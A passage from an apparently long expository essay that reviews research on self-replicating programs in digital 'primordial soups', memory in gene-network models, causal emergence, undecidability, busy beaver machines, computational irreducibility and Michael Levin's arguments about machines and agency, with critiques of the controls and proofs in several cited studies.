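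|---|---|---|
| Random | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written self-replicator | 128 | 22% |
| Random | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random, with no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |

The first row suggests that replicators were rarely present at the start, and the last row shows that they can arise without mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that most replicators come from programs modifying themselves and one another.

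The result depends on the language. SUBLEQ has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and may then jump, but in principle it can compute anything a Turing machine can. Its soups produced no self-replicators in billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. A particular sequence of 25 bytes turns up by chance about once in 10<sup>60</sup> tries, although many variants might work. When the researchers put a hand-written replicator into the soup, it often took over quickly, so the difficulty is getting the first one. By contrast, one version of the language Forth has a single-byte self-replicator, and its copies took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs.

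The ability to compute anything a Turing machine can does not guarantee self-replication. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, constructed a cellular automaton (a row of cells that all follow one local rule) that can run any Turing machine, and proved that it cannot sustain non-trivial self-replication.

### Finding the first replicator without interaction

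Compression reveals a replicator only after it has spread. A run in which copies never took over might have contained no replicators, or several that died out. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, therefore built a detector that tests one program at a time. The team is at Google, and two of its members co-wrote the 2024 study.

The detector puts the program in the left half of a string twice its length, fills the right half with random bytes and runs the result. To test whether the copies also work, it then moves the right half to the left, adds new random bytes on the right and runs the string again, for five runs in all. It runs this whole chain nine times and counts the positions at which at least three of the nine final left halves match the original program. It also counts the positions at which at least three of the right halves match one another, and takes the lower count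 as the score. A program that scores 48 or more out of 64 counts as a self-replicator, though any threshold above about 20 gives similar results. Unrelated random strings would score close to zero, since three out of nine random bytes agree at only about one position in 780.

Using this detector, Knierim and colleagues found that BFF takes about 2.5 million interactions on average to produce its first self-replicator. Each interaction can change two programs, so this amounts to 5 million programs tested. They then removed interaction altogether. In the simplest version, they drew every byte of every program at random. In others, they started with random programs and redrew only a small share of the bytes at each step. They also varied how likely each byte was:

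- **Uniform:** all 256 values are equally likely.
- **BFF's own frequencies:** bytes are as common as they are in what BFF programs write shortly before copies take over.
- **Half instructions:** each byte has an even chance of being an instruction.
- **Half instructions, with 64:** the same, but the value 64 counts as an instruction. This makes it easier for the two heads to start at the same place in the two programs, so that a copy lands in the right position.

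The table gives the average number of programs tested, in millions, before the first replicator. The figure to beat is BFF's 5 million.

| Share of bytes redrawn | Uniform | BFF's own frequencies | Half instructions | Half instructions, with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | 1.7 | 0.45 | 0.094 |
| 1 in 50 | 200 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.52 |
| 1 in 100 | 440 | 19 | 4.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 200 | 950 | 35 | 7.9 | 1.9 |

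BFF needs about a sixth as many programs as uniform sampling, but 11 times as many as the half-instruction distribution and about 53 times as many as the best one. (Knierim and colleagues give this last factor as roughly 25, which fits a comparison with the number of interactions.)

### Is a tuned distribution a fair comparison?

Ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, so a uniformly random program contains 2.5 instructions on average, fewer than the five in the copying loop above. A program from the half-instruction distribution contains 32, so we should expect programs of this kind to copy themselves more often.

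Whether the comparison is fair depends on what we want to know. Someone searching for self-replicators efficiently knows which bytes are instructions and can use that knowledge, so the half-instruction distribution is a reasonable baseline for judging interaction as a search method. That distribution doesn't rely on knowing how a replicator works, but the researchers used such knowledge when they added the value 64 to help copies land in the right place.

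We might instead ask whether interaction produces replicators sooner than chance would in an unprepared soup. BFF starts from uniform bytes, so the fair comparison is then with the first column, where BFF does better. Its advantage is even larger when the random process changes bytes at a rate similar to BFF's. In the dialect of BFF that Knierim and colleagues mainly used, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50 bytes change per interaction before copies take over. At those rates, uniform mutation needs 40 to 88 times as many programs as BFF.

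The byte distribution taken from BFF itself helps explain this advantage. Sampling whole programs from it is 17 times faster than uniform sampling, even though each program is drawn independently. Much of interaction's effect may therefore come from making useful bytes more common, without gradually assembling working parts. But Knierim and colleagues measured these frequencies shortly before copies took over, when early replicators may already have been copying their own bytes. Measuring the frequencies before the detector finds any replicator would avoid this problem.

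A second experiment counts against gradual assembly. Knierim and colleagues call it a merger when a program copies a run of bytes that had not been copied together before. They cancelled any interaction whose merger was built from too many earlier ones. Replicators still appeared under a strict limit, but somewhat later. The researchers also banned all copying until a replicator appeared, so that programs could change bytes only with `+` and `-`. A replicator still appeared within 50 million epochs in 40 percent of runs.

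The reanalysis therefore undermines the idea that interaction is an unusually good way to find self-replicators, but it doesn't overturn the results of the 2024 runs. In the runs without mutation, interaction was the only source of change, and copies still took over in about half of those runs.

### Why spread needs interaction

A replicator found by random sampling stays a single program because it has no neighbour to write over. It can fill a soup only by interacting with other programs. The limits on mergers likewise stopped replicators from taking over but not from appearing.

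Many replicators may appear and die out. If every program in the 2024 soup took part in one interaction per epoch, 2.5 million interactions would take only about 38 epochs, but most of the 2024 runs went 16,000 epochs without a takeover. Replicators may be rarer in the 2024 dialect, or most of them may be much more fragile than the hand-written one. Knierim and colleagues report very similar results in several dialects, which makes fragility the more likely explanation. Applying the detector throughout the original runs would settle the question.

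Findings about what happens after replicators spread have held up better under controls. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) used random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor. Each program had to evaluate a polynomial, such as a quadratic, for a few inputs. If it succeeded, its chance of interacting with another program in that epoch rose from 30 percent to 100 percent, minus a penalty in some runs for taking many steps. The system never copied a program as a reward, so a program that solved its task could spread only if it could also copy itself.

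The first replicators filled all 32 bytes with instructions for copying, which left no room for anything else. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later replicators needed only a few bytes for copying because they used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory at once. The number of solved tasks then grew.

To test whether the tasks caused this change, Cicala and colleagues also ran soups where solving a task made no difference. The compact replicators still took over, because they withstand mutation better, but they did so more slowly. The researchers then removed the block-copy instruction and its close relatives, and a third kind of replicator appeared, which copied one byte at a time in a loop. With tasks, it consistently replaced the first kind. Without them, it had not finished doing so after ten million epochs. Each comparison averaged 100 runs, so there is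 good evidence that the tasks affect how programs copy themselves, although nobody designed this effect into the replicators.

### Can a gene network learn by association?

A regulatory network is a group of genes and proteins that raise and lower one another's activity. Levin's laboratory has looked for learning in mathematical models of these networks. Its first study, in 2021, used models in which each gene was either on or off. *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models* (Biswas, Clawson and Levin, 2022) used 35 published models in which amounts vary continuously, at rates given by differential equations.

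In Pavlov's experiments, food made a dog drool, but a bell did so only after the dog had repeatedly encountered the two together. To test a network for a similar effect, Biswas and colleagues gave three of its molecules the roles of food, bell and drool. They stimulated a molecule by holding its level at 100 times its normal maximum or at a hundredth of its normal minimum. The test had four steps.

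1. They ran the model undisturbed to find the normal range of each molecule.
2. They stimulated the "food" molecule alone and checked that the average level of the response molecule at least doubled or halved. They also checked that the "bell" molecule alone did not have this effect.
3. They stimulated both molecules at the same time.
4. They stimulated the "bell" molecule alone again. If the response now doubled or halved, they counted an associative memory.

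The researchers tried every ordered combination of three molecules, which makes 720 in a network of ten. A network's score was the share of eligible combinations that passed. They also scored four other kinds of memory, including a simple kind in which the response stays changed after the stimulus ends. Of the 35 networks, 31 showed some kind of memory.

Training changes only the amounts of the molecules, not the equations. The memory is the different state that the network settles into. Biswas and colleagues compare this to a latch, a simple electronic memory circuit, and suggest that feedback loops may explain the simpler cases. If memory only means that past stimulation specifically changes later behaviour, both a latch and these networks have it. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* reports that further stimuli can erase such memories, again without changing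 the connections.

This isn't enough to show association. In what Biswas and colleagues call transfer memory, another of the five kinds, stimulating "food" alone makes "bell" effective. The network hasn't associated the two, because the bell played no part in training. As described, the associative test doesn't exclude combinations that also pass the transfer test. Experiments on animals control for this by giving some animals the food and the bell at separate times. The same control would be easy to run on these models, and only combinations that need both stimulated together should count as Pavlovian.

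### Are biological networks special?

To test whether any network would do as well, Biswas and colleagues generated 500 random networks of ten genes each, matched to the biological ones in features such as the number of connections per molecule. Most kinds of memory were more common in the biological networks and survived better there when the researchers added or deleted connections at random. They conclude that general network dynamics cannot fully account for the memories, and suggest that evolution may have favoured some kinds.

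However, the two groups also differed in their equations. The biological models used the chemical rate laws from the original publications, while the random ones all used a single formula for gene activity with randomly chosen strengths. In the usual form of that formula, activity levels off at a ceiling. If a gene's activity is already above half the ceiling, it can never double, so the gene can pass the test only if its activity falls. The difference in scores may therefore come partly from the type of equation. A better baseline would keep the biological equations and randomise their rate constants, or rewire which molecules affect which.

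Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, took a further step. They measured 29 biological networks before, during and after training, and found that training increased their "causal emergence". This quantity compares how well the whole system predicts its own next state with how well its parts do so separately. In its basic form it is

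Φ<sup>r</sup> = I(X<sub>t</sub>; X<sub>t+1</sub>) − Σ<sub>i</sub> I(X<sub>t</sub><sup>i</sup>; X<sub>t+1</sub>),

where X<sub>t</sub> is the state of the whole at time *t*, X<sub>t</sub><sup>i</sup> is the state of part *i*, and I measures in bits how much one thing tells us about another.

Suppose two lamps will both be on at the next moment if exactly one of them is on now, and both off otherwise. If all four starting states are equally likely, knowing the state of both lamps lets us predict the next state exactly, which gives us one bit of information. Knowing the state of only one lamp gives us none, so Φ<sup>r</sup> is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. Pigozzi and colleagues say that learning can "reify the existence of an agent" over and above its parts. The lamps have as much causal emergence as a system with one bit to predict can have, but they are not an agent in any of the usual senses. A rise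 in Φ<sup>r</sup> shows that a network has become more integrated, but showing that this makes it an agent would take a separate argument.

The same measure, causal emergence, has done better as a predictor. Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *Causal Architecture Dynamics Prior to Arrival of Self-replicators*, applied it to a model of early chemistry in which clumps of molecules grow and split. They call a clump a self-replicator while its mixture of molecules stays close to one that keeps recurring. Causal emergence was positively correlated with replication in 73 of 100 runs. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 50 such runs, and 73 or more would occur only a few times in a million.

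Pigozzi and Levin also trained a small neural network to predict replication in the rest of a run from causal emergence in its first quarter. It did better than networks trained on the mixture of molecules or on changes in that mixture, and better than a baseline that always gave the more common answer. Then, after each split, they added or removed whichever molecule would raise causal emergence most. Replicators lasted longer than in untouched runs, but their overall frequency was not significantly different. Lowering causal emergence made them rarer and shorter-lived. Any interference with the clump could cause some of that harm, so the experiment also needs runs in which the computer adds or removes a molecule at random. Interference alone is less likely to explain why replicators lasted longer when causal emergence was raised.

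### What a good control needs

Researchers should choose the baseline before they see the results, and say which outcome would count against their explanation. When Biswas and colleagues tried to train two associations at once, only two biological networks kept both in any combination tested, compared with roughly half of the random networks. They suggest that biological networks may have come to use their dynamics for particular functions and so have no spare capacity. That may be true, but they also proposed evolution as the reason biological networks did better with single memories. If evolution can explain both results, the comparison with random networks does not test whether evolution is responsible. In the BFF experiments, a distribution based only on the list of instructions and fixed before any run would be easier to defend than one the researchers had improved along the way.

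The measure should not depend on the interpretation it is meant to support. The replicator detector meets this condition, because it counts matching bytes and gives the same score whether or not we consider replicators alive. A measure also needs a known rate of false alarms. Adding random noise to the gene networks raised the number of memories by 20 percent overall, most noticeably for associative memory. Biswas and colleagues took this to mean that noise helps networks learn, but noise could also push a response past the twofold threshold by chance. They could check by running the whole test with noise and no training, then counting how many "memories" appear.

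Experimenters should also measure when a behaviour first appears separately from whether it spreads or survives, since the two can have different causes. In SUBLEQ, replicators could spread but never appeared on their own, while random sampling in BFF produced replicators that could not spread. The same distinction applies to memories in gene networks. Thirty of the biological networks showed the simplest kind of memory soon after training, but when Biswas and colleagues tested them again after delays 10 and 100 times as long, 12 had lost more than half of their memories and eight had lost them all.

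## Why can a fully known program still surprise us?

The researchers who built the sorting cells and the self-copying programs knew every rule their systems followed, but the results still surprised them. Computability theory has had an explanation for this since the 1930s. No general method can answer certain questions about programs, and for many other questions the only known method is to run the program.

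### No program can check every program

Suppose someone had written a program H that solves the halting problem. We give H the text of any program and any input. H always outputs "yes" if the program would halt on that input and "no" if it would run forever. We could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program and follows these steps:

1. Use H to find out whether that program would halt if its input were its own text.
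2. If H outputs "yes", loop forever.
3. If H outputs "no", halt.

Now we run D on its own text. If D halts, H must have output "no", which was wrong. If D runs forever, H must have output "yes", which was also wrong. So H cannot exist.

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property, a result now called Rice's theorem. Sorting every list correctly is one example. Given any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that receives a list, runs P on x, discards the result and then sorts the list. Q sorts every list if P halts on x, and otherwise it never sorts anything. A general test for sorting would therefore solve the halting problem.

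Rice's theorem covers only what a program outputs, so it doesn't apply directly to what happens while the program runs, such as a temporary fall in sortedness. It also doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) note in *At the Limits of Computability* that one can encode Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that a certain Turing machine never halts. The machine searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so we know that this machine runs forever, although we didn't learn this from a general method.

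### Small programs with open questions

A program can be this difficult without being large or contrived. Langton's ant, which Christopher Langton introduced in 1986, has two rules. The ant stands on an endless grid of white and black cells, and it turns right on a white cell and left on a black one. Either way, it then flips the cell's colour and moves forward one cell. Etse (2026), in *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?*, describes what happens on an all-white grid. The ant draws symmetrical patterns for about 500 steps and then wanders erratically until about step 10,000. After that it repeats a 104-step cycle forever, and each cycle carries it two cells sideways and two cells up or down, along a diagonal "highway".

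In every simulation so far that began with finitely many black cells, the ant seems to have ended up on a highway. Nobody has proved that it always must, and *Sideways on the highways* (2025) gives a reason for caution. It presents two ants that follow longer lists of turning rules and build highways from some finite starting patterns but not from others.

We can, however, prove without simulation that the ant never stays within a bounded area. If it did, it would return to some cells infinitely often. Consider the rightmost of these cells, and the highest one if there are several. The ant makes a quarter turn at every step, so it alternates between horizontal and vertical moves, just as it alternates between the light and dark squares of an imaginary chessboard. It therefore enters the chosen cell either always horizontally or always vertically. Suppose it enters horizontally. The ant eventually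 stops visiting the cells directly above and to the right, so from then on it must enter from the left and leave downwards, which is a right turn. But the cell changes colour at each visit, so the next turn is a left turn, which takes the ant upwards, a contradiction. The vertical case fails for the same reason.

Etse also reports a proof that the ant is computationally universal, meaning that, given a suitable starting pattern, it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Some questions about its path are therefore undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them for every starting pattern. If the highway conjecture is true, the patterns that make these questions undecidable must contain infinitely many cells of each colour. *Complexity of Langton's Ant* explains that we could answer any question about a finite pattern by running the ant until the highway appeared, since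 its path is easy to predict from there.

Conway's Game of Life is universal too. A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A small pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, and streams of gliders can serve as the signals in a computer, with collisions between them acting as logic gates. No algorithm can therefore decide for every starting pattern whether all the cells will eventually die. Rule 110 is simpler and uses a single row of cells, each black or white. In the next row, a cell is black if the cell above it or that cell's right-hand neighbour is black, unless both of them and the left-hand neighbour are black. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that Rule 110 is universal.

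The mathematician Tibor Radó defined the busy beaver number BB(n) as the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before it halts. For example, BB(2) = 6, BB(3) = 21 and BB(4) = 107. No algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, we could decide whether any such machine halts on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps, since a machine that hasn't halted by then never will. But that problem is undecidable.

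In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The proof that no five-state machine runs longer before halting came only in 2024. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. The proof used the proof-checking program Coq to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and it solved the halting problem for five-state machines on a blank tape.

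The busy beaver value for six states is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound that an online contributor called mxdys established in June 2025. The bound is defined using towers of tens, in which each ten is the exponent of the one below. The first tower has eight tens, the second has as many tens as the value of the first, and the third has as many as the value of the second. One six-state machine runs for more steps than the value of the third tower before halting.

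In August 2026, Dos Santos and colleagues counted 1,094 six-state machines for which nobody knew whether they would ever halt. The best-known is Antihydra. After 11 steps, two whole numbers describe everything it does: a counter a, starting at 0, and a number n, starting at 4.

- If n is even, add 2 to a and replace n with 3n/2 + 2.
- If n is odd and a is above 0, subtract 1 from a and replace n with (3n + 3)/2.
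- If n is odd and a is 0, halt.

The pairs (a, n) begin (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36), (7, 56), (9, 86), (11, 131), (10, 198). If odd and even values of n came up like tosses of a fair coin, the counter a would tend to rise. The chance of ever halting from the last of these pairs would be about 1 in 200, and it would shrink further as the counter grew. So Antihydra probably runs forever, but the values of n aren't random, and nobody has proved that it never halts.

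Antihydra resembles the Collatz problem, in which we repeatedly halve a number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. No one has proved whether this always leads to 1. Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can settle every problem of this general type, but *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) points out that his result does not directly make the Collatz problem undecidable, because that problem is one fixed case. Antihydra is also one fixed case, so a proof about it might still be found.

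Proof has a known limit for larger machines. In a post on the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) reports a 230-state machine that halts if and only if ZFC, the usual axioms for mathematics, is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove this, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent ZFC cannot prove its own consistency.

### Surprise with nothing missing from the rules

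Undecidability concerns questions with no time limit, such as whether a program will ever halt or ever reach a particular state. We can always find out what a program will be doing after a million steps by running it that long. Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility concerns whether there is a quicker way. Astronomers can calculate the date of a distant eclipse without working through every day before it. A process is computationally irreducible if it allows no such shortcut, so that predicting its result takes about as much work as running it.

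Wolfram's favourite example is Rule 30, another rule for a single row of cells. A new cell copies the colour of the cell above and to the left if the other two cells above are both white, and takes the opposite colour otherwise. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a triangle whose middle column looks like a record of coin tosses. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for an answer to each of three questions about this column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least n steps. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page from an independent project, all three were still open in October 2026. The third is, in effect, whether the column is irreducible. Complexity theorists have proved that some computations have no large shortcut, but they haven't proved it for this column.

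Other parts of the same triangle do have shortcuts. Each diagonal parallel to the right-hand edge repeats after a number of rows that is a power of two, so we can find a cell a trillion rows down it by working out only one full cycle. Whether a system is irreducible therefore depends on which question we ask about it.

The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea in 1997 to define weak emergence. A large-scale pattern is weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale rules and starting conditions, but we can derive it only by simulation. The ant's highway is a good candidate, but the ant's escape from every bounded area isn't, because we can prove it in a paragraph without simulation.

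A strongly emergent whole would have causal powers that do not follow, even in principle, from its parts and their rules. If an ant on the highway turned left on a white cell, against its rule, because the highway required it, that might be evidence of strong emergence. No correctly running program can do this, because its rules fix every step. When a program surprises us, it is because we had not worked out a consequence of its rules.

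Sorting is a simpler case because every swap reduces the number of inversions, so the sort must finish and undecidability is not involved. The clustering was surprising because nobody had measured it, and few people had reason to mix sorting rules in one list before Zhang and colleagues did.

### Is irreducibility the foundation of agency?

If organisms are hard to predict in the way Rule 30 seems to be, that may be part of what makes them agents. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) develops this idea in a series of definitions and theorems. Its main claim is that a truly autonomous system must be unpredictable from outside because some questions about its future are undecidable. Azadi argues that autonomy requires the full power of a universal Turing machine, that this power makes some questions undecidable, and that undecidability leads to irreducibility.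 Each step has a gap, and the paper's definition of irreducibility does not work.

Azadi defines a process P as irreducible if, for some constant c and almost all inputs i,

K(P(i) | i) ≥ T(i) − c,

where T(i) is the number of steps that P takes on input i, and K(P(i) | i) is the length of the shortest program that produces the output P(i) from i. But P is itself a program that produces P(i) from i. The shortest such program therefore cannot be longer than P, apart from a fixed allowance for translating between programming languages. So the left-hand side never rises above a fixed number, however long P runs. The inequality can hold for almost all inputs only if P almost always finishes within some fixed number of steps. This excludes Rule 110, which is Azadi's own example of an irreducible process.

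The definition treats the length of a description as if it were the time needed to work out what it describes. The first million rows of Rule 30 have a very short description (the rule, the starting cell and the number 1,000,000) but take a long time to work out. For the same reason, Azadi is wrong that an irreducible system with fixed rules generates new information, in this sense, at a steady rate. Each tenfold increase in the number of rows adds only three or four bits to the description. Charles Bennett's "logical depth", which Azadi mentions as a possible refinement, measures how long a very short program takes to produce a result and is closer to what the theory needs.

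The definition of autonomy requires a system to have internal states that do not depend only on its current input, to take some actions that come from its internal logic, and to be able to sense and change its surroundings. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 appears to meet all three conditions with only two internal states. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on what happened earlier, so the thermostat has an internal state that affects what it does. It also senses the room and warms it.

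Azadi's first theorem nevertheless states that an autonomous system must be as powerful as a universal Turing machine if it aims to achieve "arbitrary goal states". The proof matches each state of a universal machine to a different state of the agent, then chooses the agent's rules to copy the machine's. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the agent has enough states, and we cannot choose the rules of an agent that already exists. At most, the proof shows that some autonomous systems are universal. Taking "arbitrary goal states" to mean that the system can achieve every goal could fill the gap, because one of those goals is to imitate a universal machine. But this assumes the conclusion, and no bacterium or person can achieve every goal. The theorem about undecidability is stated without this condition and applied to every autonomous agent.

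The undecidability result is correct for a system that really is universal, but it would apply equally to a laptop with unlimited memory. So it cannot provide the "principled distinction" between autonomous and non-autonomous systems that Azadi wants.

The last step, from undecidability to irreducibility, also fails. A universal Turing machine can be slowed down so that it performs its first step at tick 1, its second at tick 2, its third at tick 4, its fourth at tick 8, and so on. Whether it ever halts is still undecidable, but its state at any given tick is easy to work out, because even after a million ticks it has performed only 20 steps. Azadi's proof assumes that a shortcut to the state at each moment would help settle whether something ever happens, but the shortcut would only let us check each moment faster, and there would still be infinitely many moments to check.

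Better definitions might repair some of this, so we should also test the idea apart from the proofs. Rule 30 shows that being hard to predict is not enough for agency. If we flip one cell, the change spreads through later rows and nothing restores the old pattern, so the system isn't an agent even in the minimal cybernetic sense. Azadi could accept this, since the theory also requires a goal.

The opposite case is harder for the theory to absorb. Suppose a heating controller closes a fifth of the gap between the room's temperature and its target every minute. If the target is 20 degrees and the room starts at 10, the temperature after t minutes is

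20 − 10 × 0.8<sup>t</sup>.

After ten minutes the room is at 18.9 degrees, which we can calculate without working through the first nine minutes. If someone opens a window for a while, the controller will bring the room back towards 20. It regulates towards a target and is still about as predictable as a system can be.

A heating controller is not a real agent in the organisational sense, as Azadi might reply, but making it less predictable would not turn it into one. Being good at reaching a goal also tends to make a system's outcome more predictable. Someone who cannot guess a strong chess program's next move can still be fairly sure it will beat a beginner.

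Azadi also offers a more modest account, in which agency arises when a system with well-adapted rules pursues its goal in real time, in surroundings that nobody can predict by a shortcut. This reasonably describes what many organisms face, but it also describes a thermostat in changeable weather, where the unpredictability comes from the weather.

The paper does not apply its own criterion consistently either. It defines a minimal agent as "a computational system", but later states that AI systems "cannot possess genuine agency or autonomy", however complex they are. A computer can run Rule 110, so if no computer can be an agent, irreducibility cannot be what distinguishes agents from other systems. The further requirements in Azadi's fuller definitions would separate an organism from a computer. These include that an agent must harness energy to maintain its own organisation and that nobody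 could list its possible actions in advance.

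## Do formal models leave something out even of simple machines?

Azadi denies agency to every computer, however complex, but Levin thinks nobody understands even simple machines well enough to say that. His 2025 essay *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* addresses a long dispute between mechanists, who explain an organism by the workings of its parts, and organicists, who hold that the whole organism has powers such explanations don't capture. In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* (2025), Levin and Watson trace the dispute to an apparent mismatch between the goals that living agents pursue and the molecules that carry out everything they do.

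Levin argues that mechanists and organicists both wrongly assume there is one correct picture of what a living thing is. He thinks every picture leaves something out, for machines as much as for animals. In his view, organicists who say a machine can't have goals have accepted the mechanists' main claim, that anyone who knows a machine's parts knows all about it.

### Words as ways of dealing with a system

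Levin thinks that when we call something a machine or an agent, we are proposing a way of dealing with it. We have to alter a mechanical clock's parts to change what it does, but with a thermostat we can just reset the target. We can train a dog without knowing how its brain works, and we can give a person reasons. Levin calls this range the spectrum of persuadability. A system's place on it depends on which tools work, which we can find out only by experiment. It also depends on our purpose, since an orthopaedic surgeon does well to treat a body as a mechanical device and a psychotherapist does not.

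The spectrum is part of the TAME (Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere) framework. Closer To Truth's *Levin’s Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a summary that Levin checked in July 2026, describes cognition as a matter of degree, extending at least down to chemical networks.

The approach has had some success in biology. In the talk *Patterns of Form and Behavior Beyond Emergence*, Levin describes experiments on flatworms. A piece cut from the middle of the worm normally regrows one head and one tail. His group changed the tissue's electrical state without altering any genes, and the piece grew two heads. When they cut up the two-headed worms, the pieces grew two heads again. The idea that the tissue stores a target, as a thermostat does, gave the researchers something to look for and change. Levin would agree with a mechanist that the electrical state is itself a mechanism,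 as is the dial on a thermostat.

Levin's account has more trouble with ethics. In *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology*, the philosopher Matthew Segall reports Levin's warning that misclassifying a system can lead to serious moral lapses. But if "agent" only names a set of tools that works for us, it is hard to see what we would get wrong by misclassifying something. A jailer might manage prisoners very efficiently by treating them as mechanisms. Segall noticed a related shift in his conversation with Levin, who emphasised the ethics of relationships but also spoke of making our interactions as efficient as possible.

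### A program with three steps

Levin's essay includes a picture of a Turing machine with a French caption meaning "this is not a Turing machine", after René Magritte's painting of a pipe. The caption is true of the picture. It would also be true of a laptop, which has limited memory and can break. But a Turing machine is itself a mathematical object, and there is nothing more to it than its rules, states and tape. We therefore need to know what is supposed to be missing. Someone who says that a formal model doesn't capture a behaviour might mean any of these things:

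- The specification doesn't mention the behaviour.
- The programmer didn't foresee it.
- The program, the order of execution and the input do not together entail it.
- It occurs only in the physical device, as faults, delays and heat do.

A very short program can separate them. A teacher has a list of three pupils in alphabetical order and wants them in order of their marks, lowest first. The program has three steps:

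1. Compare places 1 and 2, and swap the pupils if the left one's mark is larger.
2. Do the same with places 2 and 3.
3. Do the same with places 1 and 2 again.

The table lists the complete run, next to a run of a second version that also swaps pupils whose marks are equal.

| | Swap if larger | Swap if larger or equal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ann 2, Bob 2, Cem 1 | Ann 2, Bob 2, Cem 1 |
| After step 1 | Ann 2, Bob 2, Cem 1 | Bob 2, Ann 2, Cem 1 |
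| After step 2 | Ann 2, Cem 1, Bob 2 | Bob 2, Cem 1, Ann 2 |
| After step 3 | Cem 1, Ann 2, Bob 2 | Cem 1, Bob 2, Ann 2 |

Both versions meet the specification because they put the marks in order. The first also keeps Ann ahead of Bob, so pupils with equal marks stay in alphabetical order. The specification doesn't require this, and a programmer who never thought about ties would not have foreseen it. We might be tempted to say that the list remembers its earlier order.

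The program still entails that Ann and Bob, who have equal marks, stay in the same order. It swaps only neighbours, so they could change order only by swapping with each other, and the first version never swaps equal marks.

We also need the order of execution to work out the run. If a computer did step 3 before step 2, it would finish with Ann 2, Cem 1, Bob 2, which isn't sorted. In cell-view sorting, the cells' rules don't determine which of two possible swaps happens first, so a full description of a run has to include that order.

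A physical computer can also depart from its program. If a stray particle flipped one bit of memory before the run and changed Bob's mark from 2 (binary 10) to 0, Bob would come first. The program doesn't describe stray particles or the computer's temperature.

The sorting experiments support Levin's claim in the first two senses, because clustering was neither specified nor expected. They do not support it in the physical sense. Levin stresses in the same talk that the algorithm assumes reliable hardware and has no provision for a broken cell. But Zhang and colleagues programmed the frozen cells in the experiments, so those cells are part of the formal description of the run rather than broken hardware.

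The remaining question is whether the algorithm entails these behaviours. Levin says that it neither states nor predicts them, although they are consistent with it. This is fair if he means the rules alone, which are consistent with many different runs. But the program, the input and the order of execution together allow only one run, so they entail any behaviour that is consistent with them. To test this, someone could record the order of execution, repeat the run on several computers and look for a difference that no hardware fault explains, which Levin does not claim to have seen.

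### If the program entails every step, is anything missing?

A mechanist would say that formal models leave nothing out of simple machines, and as far as entailment goes this is correct. Levin can answer that a complete list of steps may still leave us ignorant. Someone could read every line of the table without noticing that ties stay in order, and the table doesn't show what will happen with a different class, as the argument about neighbours does. That argument describes the program better than the list of steps, even though it adds no new facts about this run.

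But that argument is only about comparisons and swaps. To show that we also need words such as "goal" and "motivation", Levin has to use them to make predictions that we couldn't get from a plainer description of similar length. He accepts roughly this standard in the essay, where he calls cognitive terms hypotheses that "will live or die by their consequences at the lab bench". The idea of a stored target has done well by this standard in flatworms. For the sorting cells, a difference in speed predicts most of the clustering, and nobody has shown that a motive predicts anything more.

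### Does Levin erase the difference between organisms and machines?

The systems biologist Jaeger, an organicist, objects in a blog post called "Why TAME is lame" that Levin erases the difference between organisms and machines. According to a participant in the online discussion *Where Does the Mind Start. Michael Levin offers some clarity*, the complaint is that Levin says cells have minds and intelligence but, when pressed to explain this, falls back on hardware, software and control loops, so the word "intelligence" adds nothing. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) compares living systems with algorithms and concludes that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so.

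Levin had answered part of this in advance, in a paper with the computer scientist Joshua Bongard. Bongard and Levin (2021), in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, define a machine as a device built on rational principles that let us predict its behaviour, to some degree of accuracy, at the scales we choose. They then argue that most of the features people use to set machines apart from life are out of date:

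- **Predictability:** Engineers train swarms of robots to behave in ways that do not reduce to the actions of single robots.
- **Human design:** Evolutionary algorithms, which score random variants and copy the better ones with changes, have produced jet engines and robots.
- **Efficiency:** Machines produced in this way often contain duplicated and overlapping parts, as organisms do.

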